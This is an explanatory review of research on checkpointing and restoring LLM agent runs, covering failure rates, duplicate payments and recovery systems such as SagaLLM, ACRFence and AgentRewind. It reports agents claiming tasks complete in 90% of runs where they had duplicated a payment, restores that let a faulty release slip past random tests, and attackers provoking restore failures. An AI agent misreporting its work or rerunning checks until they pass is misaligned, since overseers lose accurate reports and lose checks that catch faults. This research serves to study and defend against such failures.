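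In one memory and state issue, Flowise sometimes failed to find checkpoints it had stored. In another, the final state in Google's ADK was missing some updates from parallel agents. Rehman and colleagues also list seven recovery failures. In one, OpenAI's agent framework blocked an agent's answer but left it in the conversation history. If the programmer continued that conversation, the model would read the blocked answer as if it had been accepted.

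The study is less useful for finding remedies. Rehman and colleagues identified a cause for 57.2% of the issues and a solution for 45.2%. The most common cause of orchestration issues was a "workflow problem", which is hardly more specific than "orchestration issue".

### What issue trackers leave out

A bug tracker doesn't record how many runs succeeded, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Chen and colleagues found 214 workflow bugs for Microsoft Agent Framework and 59 for Langflow, although Langflow had about 13 times as many GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Microsoft's framework may be less reliable, or its users may write more detailed reports. Zhu and colleagues warn that the number of users, their willingness to report and the visibility of a symptom all affect such counts.

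Silent failures are often missing from bug reports too. If the code review wrongly reports no faults, as it may after someone renames a LangGraph field, the programmer has no reason to doubt it and doesn't file a report. Other users notice a failure but fix their own copy or restart the run instead of reporting it, and companies may keep their reports in private systems.

Failures after a run resumes are probably among the most underreported. They happen only when the run is interrupted at a particular moment, which a user may not be able to repeat. Of the 128 unsolved issues that Rehman and colleagues examined, 27 were hard to reproduce. *Safe to Resume?* avoids this difficulty by deliberately restoring agent runs from checkpoints.

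### Failed runs and their repair

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, could calculate failure rates because they ran the workflows themselves. They gave 1,387 inputs to ten workflows on Dify and Coze, platforms for building workflows mostly without writing code. Of these runs, 293 (21%) failed, with rates ranging from 13% for writing short programs to 62% for repairing real software. They added 14 failures that users had shared and called the resulting 307 cases AgentFail.

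For each failure, they looked for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 32% of cases, the failure appeared at a different step. In one example, a travel plan didn't fit the time available because the prompt for a planning agent much earlier in the workflow didn't tell the agent to allow for travel time.

More than half of the failures began in steps that used a model or agent. The most common causes were gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly written prompts. Missing input checks and wrong dependencies between steps were less common. Network trouble and unavailable services, the problems a retry is most likely to fix, were the rarest. They would probably matter more in runs that last for days.

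Ma and colleagues then had a team of four AI agents try to repair the workflows, with different amounts of information about each failure.

| What the repair agents knew | Failures repaired | Inputs that had worked before but now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the faulty step nor the cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| The faulty step | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| The faulty step and the cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

Before the repairs, successful runs outnumbered failed ones by more than three to one. A repair made without a diagnosis was therefore likely to break more runs than it fixed, though some of the inputs that stopped working might have failed on a second run even without the repair.

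Diagnosing failures automatically is hard. A model that read the record of a failed run found the faulty step 46.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when the system also replaced the output of each suspect step and reran the workflow to see whether it succeeded. Even when the model was given the faulty step and a list of possible causes, it chose the right cause only 45.6% of the time.

Repairs worked best on simple faults inside one step. The agents could often fix wrongly formatted answers without a diagnosis, for example by adding a step that checks the format. Missing input checks were also easy to add. Poor prompts were much harder to repair when the agents didn't know the cause. Repairs that changed the workflow's conditions, dependencies or the way it divided the task succeeded less often and took more attempts.

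## Safe to Resume: 1,735 agent runs restored from a checkpoint

*Safe to Resume?*, a study from August 2026, examined 1,735 agent runs restored from checkpoints. In about two thirds, the checkpoint left out something the agent still needed. In about as many, the agent took a different course after the restore. The study also showed that attackers can provoke such failures to make an agent do something nobody approved. They happen without an attacker too, so the study is evidence about reliability as well as security.

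### Three scopes of checkpoint

The researchers grouped twelve systems by how much of an agent's state a checkpoint restores, then tested five of them.

| Scope | What a restore brings back | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Framework record | Messages, results and the position in the workflow | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Project files | Files in the project folder, and sometimes part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline |
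| Whole sandbox | All files in the sandbox, its memory and its running programs | E2B |

Hermes is a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, and Cline is a coding assistant that works inside a code editor. Both copy the project into a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the programmer's own. Hermes saves a copy just before it edits a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive, and it skips files larger than 10 MB. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the feature is off by default because most users never restore a copy and the copies take up disk space. According to its documentation, Cline saves a copy after each tool use, including files that the programmer's own repository doesn't track. Neither system saves running programs.

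E2B provides cloud sandboxes. It briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory together, and can start any number of new sandboxes from that snapshot. If a checker in the code review had left a test server running, the server would also be running in the new sandboxes. The snapshot includes the agent's conversation only if the agent's own program runs inside the sandbox.

None of the three scopes includes other people's systems, such as a bank or a code-hosting site.

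### What a restored run is made of

A restored run combines state from different times. In simplified notation, it is

X = ( S(t_c), U, W(t_r) )

S(t_c) is the state the checkpoint saved at time t_c. U is the agent's own state that the checkpoint left out. W(t_r) is the outside world at time t_r, when someone restores the run. U can be newer than the checkpoint if the files survived, or older if the machine started again from a fresh copy.

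Suppose the programmer restores the LangGraph snapshot from minute 12 of the code review the next morning. The reviewers' findings are from minute 12, but file A now contains an edit that a colleague made overnight, and the comment that the agents posted the evening before is still on the code-hosting site. An uninterrupted review would never start its checks with its own final comment already online. The researchers call a restore safe if an uninterrupted run could have reached the same combination of saved and external state, a requirement they call execution continuity.

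Research on crash recovery has long treated the outside world as a separate problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) defines the outside world as the input and output devices that cannot roll back.

### Five ways a restore can go wrong

Suppose an agent is organising an office party. It has a guest list, an invitation, a restaurant to book and a cake to order.

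The checkpoint may have missing state, meaning it leaves out something the agent still needs. For example, an agent adds allergies to a guest list and writes "allergies checked" in its record, but the checkpoint saves the record and not the list. The machine crashes and restarts from a fresh copy with the old list. The agent sees in its record that the check is done and orders food from the old list.

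A framework's record can also be incomplete. According to CrewAI, a restored crew doesn't run guardrails that a developer wrote as functions, such as one that rejects a report without line numbers. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, but that may be long before anyone restores it.

With mismatched state, the restore brings back all the pieces, but from different moments. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Suppose the agent corrects the date on the invitation, and the user then restores the older files but keeps the conversation. The agent remembers correcting the date and sends out an invitation with the wrong one. The researchers' rule for consistent state is that, if H is the set of events that the restored pieces reflect,

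if e_b ∈ H and e_a ≺ e_b, then e_a ∈ H,

where e_a ≺ e_b means that event e_a led to event e_b. Here e_a is the correction and e_b is the agent reading the corrected invitation. The conversation reflects e_b, but the files don't reflect e_a.

The outside world may also have changed. The record shows that the restaurant has a table for thirty on Friday, which was true on Monday. By Wednesday, when someone restores the run, another customer has booked it. Vague wording makes such failures more likely. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in agents' state that depended on outside context, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If a note reads "book for next Friday" and someone restores the run a week later, the agent books the wrong day. The researchers advise saving exact values, such as dates and version numbers.

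An agent restored from a checkpoint sometimes makes a different choice than it did the first time. For example, the agent chooses an Italian restaurant, and the manager replies by email that the restaurant is fine. After a restore, the agent chooses a steakhouse instead. The manager's email is still in the inbox, so the agent treats it as approval for the steakhouse.

Repeated restores can also let a fault get past a random check. Suppose a software release agent runs a random sample of tests that catches a certain fault 80% of the time. If the agent goes back to the checkpoint and draws a new sample whenever the tests fail, the faulty release has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts.

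Some older recovery methods, described by Elnozahy and colleagues, avoid this problem by recording every unpredictable event and replaying the events in their original order. Temporal does much the same with its Event History, but framework checkpoints generally don't.

Finally, the agent may forget an external effect it caused. The machine might crash after the agent orders the cake but before the order is saved in the record. The restored agent may then order a second cake. Even if it doesn't, it has lost the first order number and can't easily cancel that order.

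### How the test worked

The researchers used 347 tasks. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs such as configuring a system or analysing scientific data. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved command-line work, databases and a simulated household. Each task ran on all five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The agents used the model DeepSeek-v4.

The researchers first let each run finish. They then picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it with the system's own restore function and repeated the later steps as needed. To check whether a replay took a different path, they repeated those steps three times from the same saved state, under the same outside conditions.

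Four AI agents did most of the analysis. They recorded each run, worked out which state each step depended on, listed possible failures and tested them by restoring the checkpoint. A failure counted only if it affected something that could make the task fail or change its outcome. The count therefore measures how often a restore created a risk, whether or not the task then failed.

The researchers also inspected every case by hand and found that 96.6% of the reported cases of missing state were real and that the software had caught 90% of the forgotten effects. The software made no mistakes on the other three failures. These are good results, but the same team wrote the definitions and judged the cases.

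### The results by scope

The table shows the share of the 347 runs on each system in which each failure occurred.

| System | Missing state | Mismatched state | Changed outside world | Replay takes another path | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
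| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The overall rates depend heavily on which systems the researchers chose. If E2B were excluded, the rate of missing state would be 84%. Mismatched state occurred in about 70% of runs on two systems and never on the other three.

LangGraph and CrewAI save only the framework's record, so restoring a checkpoint didn't restore the files, and nearly every task that changed files produced missing state. Neither system had mismatched state, because each saves its whole record at a single point.

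Hermes and Cline restore files, but this reduces missing state only a little because the tasks also depended on running programs, installed software and files outside the project. Restoring files also adds a new problem, since the files and the conversation can come from different moments. Hermes restores whichever set of files the user picks but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. If the user goes back ten turns, the agent still remembers nine turns of work that may no longer be in the files.

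E2B had neither problem because it saves files and memory at the same instant. But its replays still took a different path in half the runs, and the outside world still changed. Saving more of the agent's state can't prevent those failures, though it may make a different path less likely. Replays diverged more when the restored state didn't specify the next step, the conditions for success or the details of the environment, and E2B does restore the environment.

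CrewAI's results are hard to interpret because the researchers give two accounts of when it saves. They describe checkpoints "after each completed task" in the set-up, but explain the absence of changed-world failures by saying that CrewAI saves at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on anything outside. According to its documentation, CrewAI writes one checkpoint per finished task by default. Both accounts could be true if a short task came before the main one, but the researchers don't mention one. If the checkpoint came before the main work, CrewAI's 0% rate of changed-world failures is weak evidence about crews that save halfway through a long job. That timing would also help explain why missing state was so common, since the agent would have changed most files after the checkpoint.

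Cline saves throughout a run, yet its figure for failures caused by a changed outside world is 0%, with no explanation. On the 106 AgentBench tasks, LangGraph had 49 such failures and the other four systems had one in total. The tasks were the same, so the gap must come from what each system saved, when it saved, or how the model labelled the results.

### Do restored agents still finish their tasks?

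In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed the sandbox once during each task and counted how many tasks still succeeded with different amounts of restored state.

| What came back after the crash | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

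SWE-bench tasks are repairs to existing software, which rarely leave a program running, so restoring the files was enough. But many Terminal-Bench tasks depend on background programs. A team can therefore decide what to save in a checkpoint by checking whether its agents leave programs running. For the code review, saving files would probably be enough unless a checker starts a test server.

These figures support the high rates of missing state in *Safe to Resume?*, but the studies differ in how the mismatch arose. Crab's crashes destroyed the sandbox, leaving its state older than the record, whereas the files in *Safe to Resume?* survived and were newer than the record.

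In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, Wu and colleagues compared replaying the agent's recorded actions with letting a live model continue. With only the conversation restored, 6% of tasks succeeded with recorded actions and 28% with the live model, which could detect and repair gaps. With the files restored as well, 48% succeeded with recorded actions and 34% with the live model, and some of the live model's corrections made things worse.

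However, saving everything after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one machine, which was slower than restarting the crashed tasks from scratch. Most of the extra time went to writing programs' memory to disk. Crab checks what changed after each turn and saves only that. It skipped saving on 70% to 87% of turns and kept the extra time within 1.9%, while still allowing full recovery.

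### How far the rates apply

The rates from *Safe to Resume?* don't apply directly to a workflow like the code review. On LangGraph and CrewAI, every task ran through the same simple loop, in which a model chose a tool, read the result and chose again. A graph with parallel reviewers can fail in more ways. For example, reviewer C may rely on an edit that reviewer B doesn't repeat after a restart. The test was unlikely to expose such a fault in LangGraph.

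Restoring from random checkpoints probably raises the rates too. After a crash, a program normally resumes from its latest checkpoint, so little has happened since. A random checkpoint may be much older, and the restored runs had already finished, so more files and outside facts had time to change. The results apply better to a user who deliberately goes back to an earlier point than to an automatic restart.

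A replay that takes another path may turn out just as well as the original run, or better if the original was heading for a mistake. For example, a second reviewer might find a fault that the first one missed. The 67.7% measures how often something important came out differently, not which version was right.

Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few benchmark tasks did anything lasting outside the test environment. A purchasing agent places real orders, so it would have this problem at a higher rate than 2.3%.

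### Paying an invoice before or after recording it

Because the benchmarks contained few lasting external effects, the researchers built a separate test of 96 small workflows. Each one made a payment, sent a message, or created or changed a resource. The agent recorded the action after taking it in one version and before taking it in the other. The researchers forced a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted a case as failed if the agent repeated the action or skipped it when it had never happened.

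| Order | Payments (30) | Messages (31) | Resource changes (35) | All (96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | 28 failed | 29 failed | 33 failed | 90 failed (93.8%) |
| Record, then act | 29 failed | 30 failed | 34 failed | 93 failed (96.9%) |

The researchers don't explain why the few remaining cases recovered. A €300 invoice shows why most didn't:

| Order | When the crash comes | Saved record | Supplier has received | After resuming |
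|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | Before the payment | Unpaid | €0 | Agent pays, total €300 |
| Pay, then record | Between the two steps | Unpaid | €300 | Agent pays again, total €600 |
| Record, then pay | Between the two steps | Paid | €0 | Agent skips the payment, total €0 |
| Record, then pay | After the payment | Paid | €300 | Agent skips the payment, total €300 |

When the agent pays before recording the payment, the record shows "unpaid" whether the crash came before the payment or just after it. The restored agent sees the same record in both cases, so it has to make the same decision in both. If it decides to pay, it will sometimes pay twice, and if it decides not to, the payment will sometimes never happen. Recording the payment first creates the same problem, because the record then shows "paid" whether or not the agent paid before the crash.

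Adding a third record, "about to pay", before the agent pays doesn't solve this. AWS's mode for suppliers that don't accept a key works this way, and after a crash the record shows only that the payment may or may not have gone through. The record and the bank are separate systems, so a crash can always fall between a change to one and a change to the other.

The failure rates of over 90% come from forcing every crash into that gap. In normal use, the risk depends on how long the gap lasts. If it lasts two seconds in an hour-long run, and a crash is equally likely at any moment, one crash in 1,800 falls into it. But if a LangGraph node pays an invoice and then spends ten minutes of the same run writing a summary before it finishes, one crash in six falls into the gap, which is another reason to give the payment its own node.

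A record also helps only if the framework uses it after a restart. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested this without a language model, so any repeated step came from the framework itself. Khan let LangGraph 1.2.9 save the result of a finished step, killed the process and resumed the run in a new one. LangGraph ran the step again, contrary to its documentation. After an ordinary error within the same process, LangGraph kept the finished work. In the code review, pending writes would therefore preserve the findings for A and C if reviewer B failed with an error, but perhaps not if the process died.

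Khan found a similar fault in CrewAI 1.15.2 that was harder to notice. After CrewAI saved a finished step of a flow, the next step failed. When the flow was restored, CrewAI ran the finished step again, so its external effect happened twice. CrewAI had also reset the flow's counter, so it ended at 11, the same value an uninterrupted run would have produced. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked correct.

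The remaining option is to ask the bank before paying again, as Loop & Retry advises after a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't always prevent a duplicate. Suppose a payment request times out. In one case the bank never received it, and in the other the bank will process it after a delay δ. Until then, every check returns "no payment" in both cases. An agent that would pay again within time T in the first case will therefore also pay again in the second, and the supplier receives two payments whenever

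δ > T + λ,

where λ is the time a payment takes to appear in the bank's list.

Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's experiments with simulated services, waiting two minutes was enough in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour was enough in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. An idempotency key avoids the wait if the service accepts one.

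Li's agents were retrying after an error rather than being restored from a checkpoint, but a restored agent that checks with the bank has the same information. With the strongest models, 0.5% of runs produced a duplicate when the service had already acted and only the reply was lost, compared with 56% when the request was still on its way. Across all the experiments, agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so a person reading only the agent's report would usually miss the second payment.

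## ACRFence, AgentRewind and SagaLLM: research systems for safer recovery

Duplicate payments like these come from repeating an action without knowing whether the first attempt worked. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) say a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action never happened, the action is idempotent, or the service discards duplicates. They cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which agents that simply retried after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. They also cite Li's experiments, in which sending an idempotency key with every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

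### Five responses to a failure

Wang and colleagues list five responses, which work under different conditions and leave different risks. The table's examples come from the purchasing agent and the code review.

| Response | What happens | Where it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The same action runs again | A request for a price that got no reply | A duplicate, if the action did take effect |
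| Replan | The agent looks for another way to the goal | A supplier that has run out of bolts | The new plan rests on the same mistaken belief |
| Rollback | The software restores an earlier saved state | A checker that broke the code it was testing | Effects outside the saved state remain |
| Compensation | A second action makes up for the first | An order that the supplier lets customers cancel | The cancellation fails or costs money |
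| Escalation | A person decides | A payment whose outcome the agent can't check | The person answers late or lacks the facts |

Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and trace each error to its origin. The agents responded to the error in 34 of the runs, usually by replanning or retrying. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

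One model judged that restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgements. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run where a good response to an error prevented failure.

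A calculation in the same paper, using numbers Wang and colleagues chose for illustration, suggests how much repairing errors can help. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the run. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never repaired, compared with about 60% if each step taken with an error also has a 25% chance of repairing it.

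### SagaLLM: cancelling a trip in reverse order

A database transaction that stays open for hours can block everyone else who needs the same data. In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into short ones that each commit on their own, and giving each a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. They called the result a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to language-model agents. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ, and if step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

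Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. A model proposes itineraries, the traveller chooses one, and five bookings follow: the flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. The table shows what happens if the train booking fails.

| Step | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the flight to Berlin | Succeeds |
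| T₂ | Book the Berlin hotel | Succeeds |
| T₃ | Book the train to Cologne | Fails |
| C₂ | Cancel the Berlin hotel | Depends on the hotel's cancellation policy |
| C₁ | Cancel the flight to Berlin | The airline may charge a fee |

The last two bookings never start. The planning model receives an error report and revises the itinerary, and the traveller approves the new version before booking begins again.

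Cancelling in reverse order matters if a cancellation also fails. A traveller who still has the flight can find another hotel in Berlin, but a hotel room there is little use without the flight. To cancel a booking, the system needs its reference, price and cancellation deadline. SagaLLM keeps these in a log outside the model's context window, so a cancellation doesn't depend on them still being in the context.

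Cancelling a flight because a train is full seems excessive, since most travellers would look for a later train. Chang and Geng also keep a graph of which bookings depend on which, and they want the model to replan only the affected part of the trip. But their workflow cancels bookings before it replans. Looking for another train first would often be cheaper. It would also avoid losing the hotel room, which another guest can book as soon as the saga releases it.

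If the train request timed out, the railway may have sold the ticket anyway, but the formula starts compensation with the hotel and so wouldn't cancel the ticket. Long and Runkle's advice for LangGraph, to undo the failed step too, would cover this case. Chang and Geng mention reversing a failed step elsewhere in the paper, so an implementation might handle it.

Chang and Geng use the trip to illustrate the design, but did not test it. Their tests, from March 2025, were four scheduling problems from a benchmark they also built. In one, friends have to reach a wedding near Boston by 3:00 pm and collect clothes from a tailor who closes at 2:00. At 1:00 an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but didn't change the driver's travel time. DeepSeek R1 sent the driver to the airport, although the driver had already been there.

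SagaLLM avoids the second mistake by keeping a log of completed actions that a new plan can't rewrite. It works out the delay from the part of the journey still to come:

new travel time = time already driven + M × time remaining,

where M is the factor by which the accident slows traffic. The driver had left the airport at 12:50 for a 30-minute drive to the tailor. At 1:00, 10 minutes were over and 20 remained, so the drive takes 10 + 3 × 20 = 70 minutes and ends at 2:00, just as the tailor closes. If the car had already passed the accident, no delay applies, so the system also has to know where the car is.

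Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but OpenAI's o1 produced a workable plan in which another friend went to the tailor and everyone arrived by 2:40. The paper presents such cases one at a time and gives no success rates. None of the four problems contains a booking, so the tests don't show whether the compensations work.

### Actions with no undo

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. The survey calls SagaLLM's approach the most principled response to external effects. *POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM because a model writes the compensating steps while it builds the workflow, and people can examine the rollback only after it has run. POLAR instead derives the recovery steps from a structured description of the tools and shows them before anyone approves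 the action.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs every tool call before it runs. After a failure, it looks up a compensating action for each call in the log. If it can't find one, it makes the risky assumption that the tool has no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that reads a file, but the software would assume the same of a tool that sends email, because a sent email has no compensating action either.

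*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions beforehand into those the system can compensate fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. Delaying an action is better still when it can wait. Cordon, one of the systems Wang and colleagues compare, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. The code review could hold its comments this way until every check had finished. A flight booking can't always wait, because the hotel dates depend on it.

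### ACRFence: recognising a reworded request

Compensation also requires somebody to notice the mistake, and a duplicate payment can look like two ordinary ones. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes at a later step. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again, but the model generates a different reference number, so the bank treats this as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000.

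The usual protections assume that a retry sends the same request. But after a restore, a language model writes the request again, and the new version can differ slightly even with the model's randomness turned off. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in all twelve frameworks they surveyed.

The purchasing agent avoids this by using a key that ordinary code builds from the workflow's ID, and by reusing the model's recorded choice instead of having the model choose again. Neither method works well if the restored agent has a good reason to do something else. For example, the bank could treat a payment to Carol as a repeat of the payment to Bob because both have the same key.

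ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call, with its arguments and the branch of the run it belongs to. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would check the details that show what the call is meant to do, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignore those that vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and times.

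| Call after the restore | What ACRFence would do |
|---|---|
| $500 to Bob, with a new reference number | Return the bank's recorded reply without contacting the bank |
| $500 to Carol | Block the call, show the earlier payment and require a declared new branch |
| Any call that uses a one-time approval from before the restore | Warn the agent that the approval is already spent |

The approach in the second row lets an agent try an alternative openly. It doesn't bring Bob's money back, so someone still has to decide whether both payments should stand.

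The comparing model can make mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how it would tell an accidental repeat from a deliberate second instalment of $500. If the crash came after the bank accepted the payment but before its reply arrived, the log has no result to return, so the agent still has to ask the bank. One-time approvals also depend on the service that accepts them, which should keep its own list of those already used.

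Their experiments test only the problem. They had not yet built the remedy, although the comparison by Wang and colleagues lists a prototype. The experiments used simulated services and a single model. All ten runs that returned to a checkpoint repeated the payment, and none of the ten uninterrupted runs did. In a second test, an approval that had already been used worked again at a service that kept no list of used approvals, and failed at a service that did. Ten runs with one model are enough to show that the failure happens, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Khan has since applied the same principle, returning the old result or declaring a new branch, in REMIT, a repair that works inside the software that saves and resumes the run.

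### AgentRewind: going back with notes

An agent can also go back on purpose because it is stuck. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save the conversation and the matching state of the project folder every time the model makes a decision. To rewind, the agent reads a list of summaries of its earlier steps, chooses one, and writes a note about what it learned on the abandoned path. The run then continues from

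(cₖ + M, sₖ),

where cₖ is the conversation at the chosen point, sₖ is the folder at the same point, and M is the collection of notes from all abandoned attempts. Earlier results come back from the log, so the agent doesn't repeat the steps before that point.

In one test task, an agent had to repair a library that reads astronomy files and then catalogue some files. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged and had to stay unchanged, but a wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite all six.

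| Method | What happened next | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The agent made new damaged files, which didn't match the originals | 9 of 10 |
| Start over, with notes | The originals came back each time, but 26 attempts each lost the finished repairs | 8 of 10 |
| AgentRewind | The agent returned to just before the catalogue step and kept its repairs | 10 of 10 |

The main test used 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues adapted from five existing benchmarks. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed and could try again. A run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for an agent that simply carried on. Two other agent programs using the same model improved from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%.

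Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| What the agent got back when it rewound | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Conversation, files and notes | 87.8% |
| Files and notes | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files | 51.2% |
| Conversation and notes | 43.9% |

The last two versions did worse than never rewinding. If only the conversation is rewound, the agent no longer knows about changes that are still in the folder. *Safe to Resume?* notes that some checkpoint designs restore parts of an agent's state independently, which allows this kind of mismatch. If the agent has no notes, it can follow the same bad plan again. That fits the 56 runs in which Wang and colleagues judged that a restore alone wouldn't help.

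The gain on ordinary work is probably smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks Zhuang and colleagues didn't rewrite, agents completed 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% when they carried on without rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues' own tasks contain many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, so a rewind has more to repair. The agents in the main test also had a reliable check after every submission, and AgentRewind needs such a check to detect a stalled run.

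AgentRewind restores only the project folder. If the agent posts a comment and then rewinds to an earlier point, the comment stays online and the agent may post it again, unless its note mentions the first comment.

### Cheaper snapshots: Crab and DeltaBox

Many tasks also need their running programs restored. Crab, by Wu and colleagues, saves only what changed in them, which keeps the extra time for saving under 2%. According to Khan, a run restored by Crab gets the saved responses for completed actions, so it doesn't repeat them.

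*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes snapshots efficient enough to take at almost every step. In the paper's measurements, one step of a coding agent changed on average 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the files in its sandbox, so a full copy would mostly duplicate unchanged data.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. To save them, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top for later changes. To go back, it switches to the older set of layers without copying any files. For running programs, it uses an operating-system function called fork, which creates a copy of a program that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. DeltaBox keeps the copy frozen and starts a new program from it when the agent goes back. It also writes a copy to disk in case it has to remove the frozen one to free memory.

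Memory and files have to come from the same moment, so DeltaBox saves them together between two actions. When it restores them, it switches the files before letting the program run.

| Sandbox | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 milliseconds | 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 from disk |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 milliseconds | 643.9 milliseconds |
| E2B, on the researchers' own machines | 1,072.0 milliseconds | 424.7 milliseconds |

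The 10.83 milliseconds don't delay the agent, because DeltaBox does this work while the model is writing its next reply. In the researchers' test, agents searched for a software repair by trying several paths and repeatedly returning to earlier states. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the other systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The code review would gain little, because a reviewer that takes one snapshot after ten minutes of reading would finish about a second sooner.

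Neither system covers changes outside the sandbox. Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, tries to cover changes both inside and outside it. It saves running programs and files with existing Linux tools. According to Wang and colleagues, it also records a compensating action for each change to a remote service. A rollback restores the sandbox and then runs those actions. Like SagaLLM, Planarian therefore depends on outside services, because the compensating actions have to exist and succeed.

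### Deciding whether a restore is safe

Yusheng Zheng, the lead author of *ACRFence*, also led a study of when software should allow a restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers four operations an agent can perform, which it calls execution edits: saving a run, splitting it into branches, returning to a saved point, and merging branches.

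In their example, an agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, and authorises a payment to supplier R. Then it restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored files contain no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L as well.

The proposed remedy is a record that the agent can't change. It contains the structure of the task, its required results, every past authorisation, and which calls refer to the same action. Repeating the approval step after a restore then reuses the first approval. An edit is safe if the remaining work can follow two rules:

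- Every step obeys the school's policy, counting everything that any branch has already authorised.
- Whatever the agent does next, it can still finish every required result that its steps so far haven't ruled out.

An edit also can't drop a required result without permission:

still required = required before − already finished − removed with permission.

An agent that deletes supplier L from its plan breaks this rule if the school still wants both options open, even if every remaining step is allowed.

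The checker lists every allowed order of steps that completes the task. It then removes any order that could leave a required result impossible to finish, and repeats this until no more need removing. Zheng and colleagues show why the repetition matters with a software release that must support both a normal procedure, which requires approval before deployment, and an emergency procedure, in which deployment comes first and a report is filed afterwards.

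| Round | Order removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deploy, then report | Once the agent has deployed, a normal release can no longer get its approval first |
| 2 | Approve, then deploy | No order is left that completes an emergency release |

Each procedure is safe alone, but the checker rejects the combination because the agent can deploy before the release type is decided. The team could avoid this by making the choice of release type a recorded first step.

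Listing the possible orders of steps can take a long time when many steps are independent. Eight calls can run in 40,320 different orders, and ten in about 3.6 million. Teams can keep the lists short by checking unrelated groups of actions, such as purchases and software releases, separately.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts an edit exactly when a safe way to continue exists. They checked the main parts in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result holds under several assumptions:

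- Every tool call passes through the trusted software, which saves each change completely or not at all.
- The agent can't alter the record or the policy.
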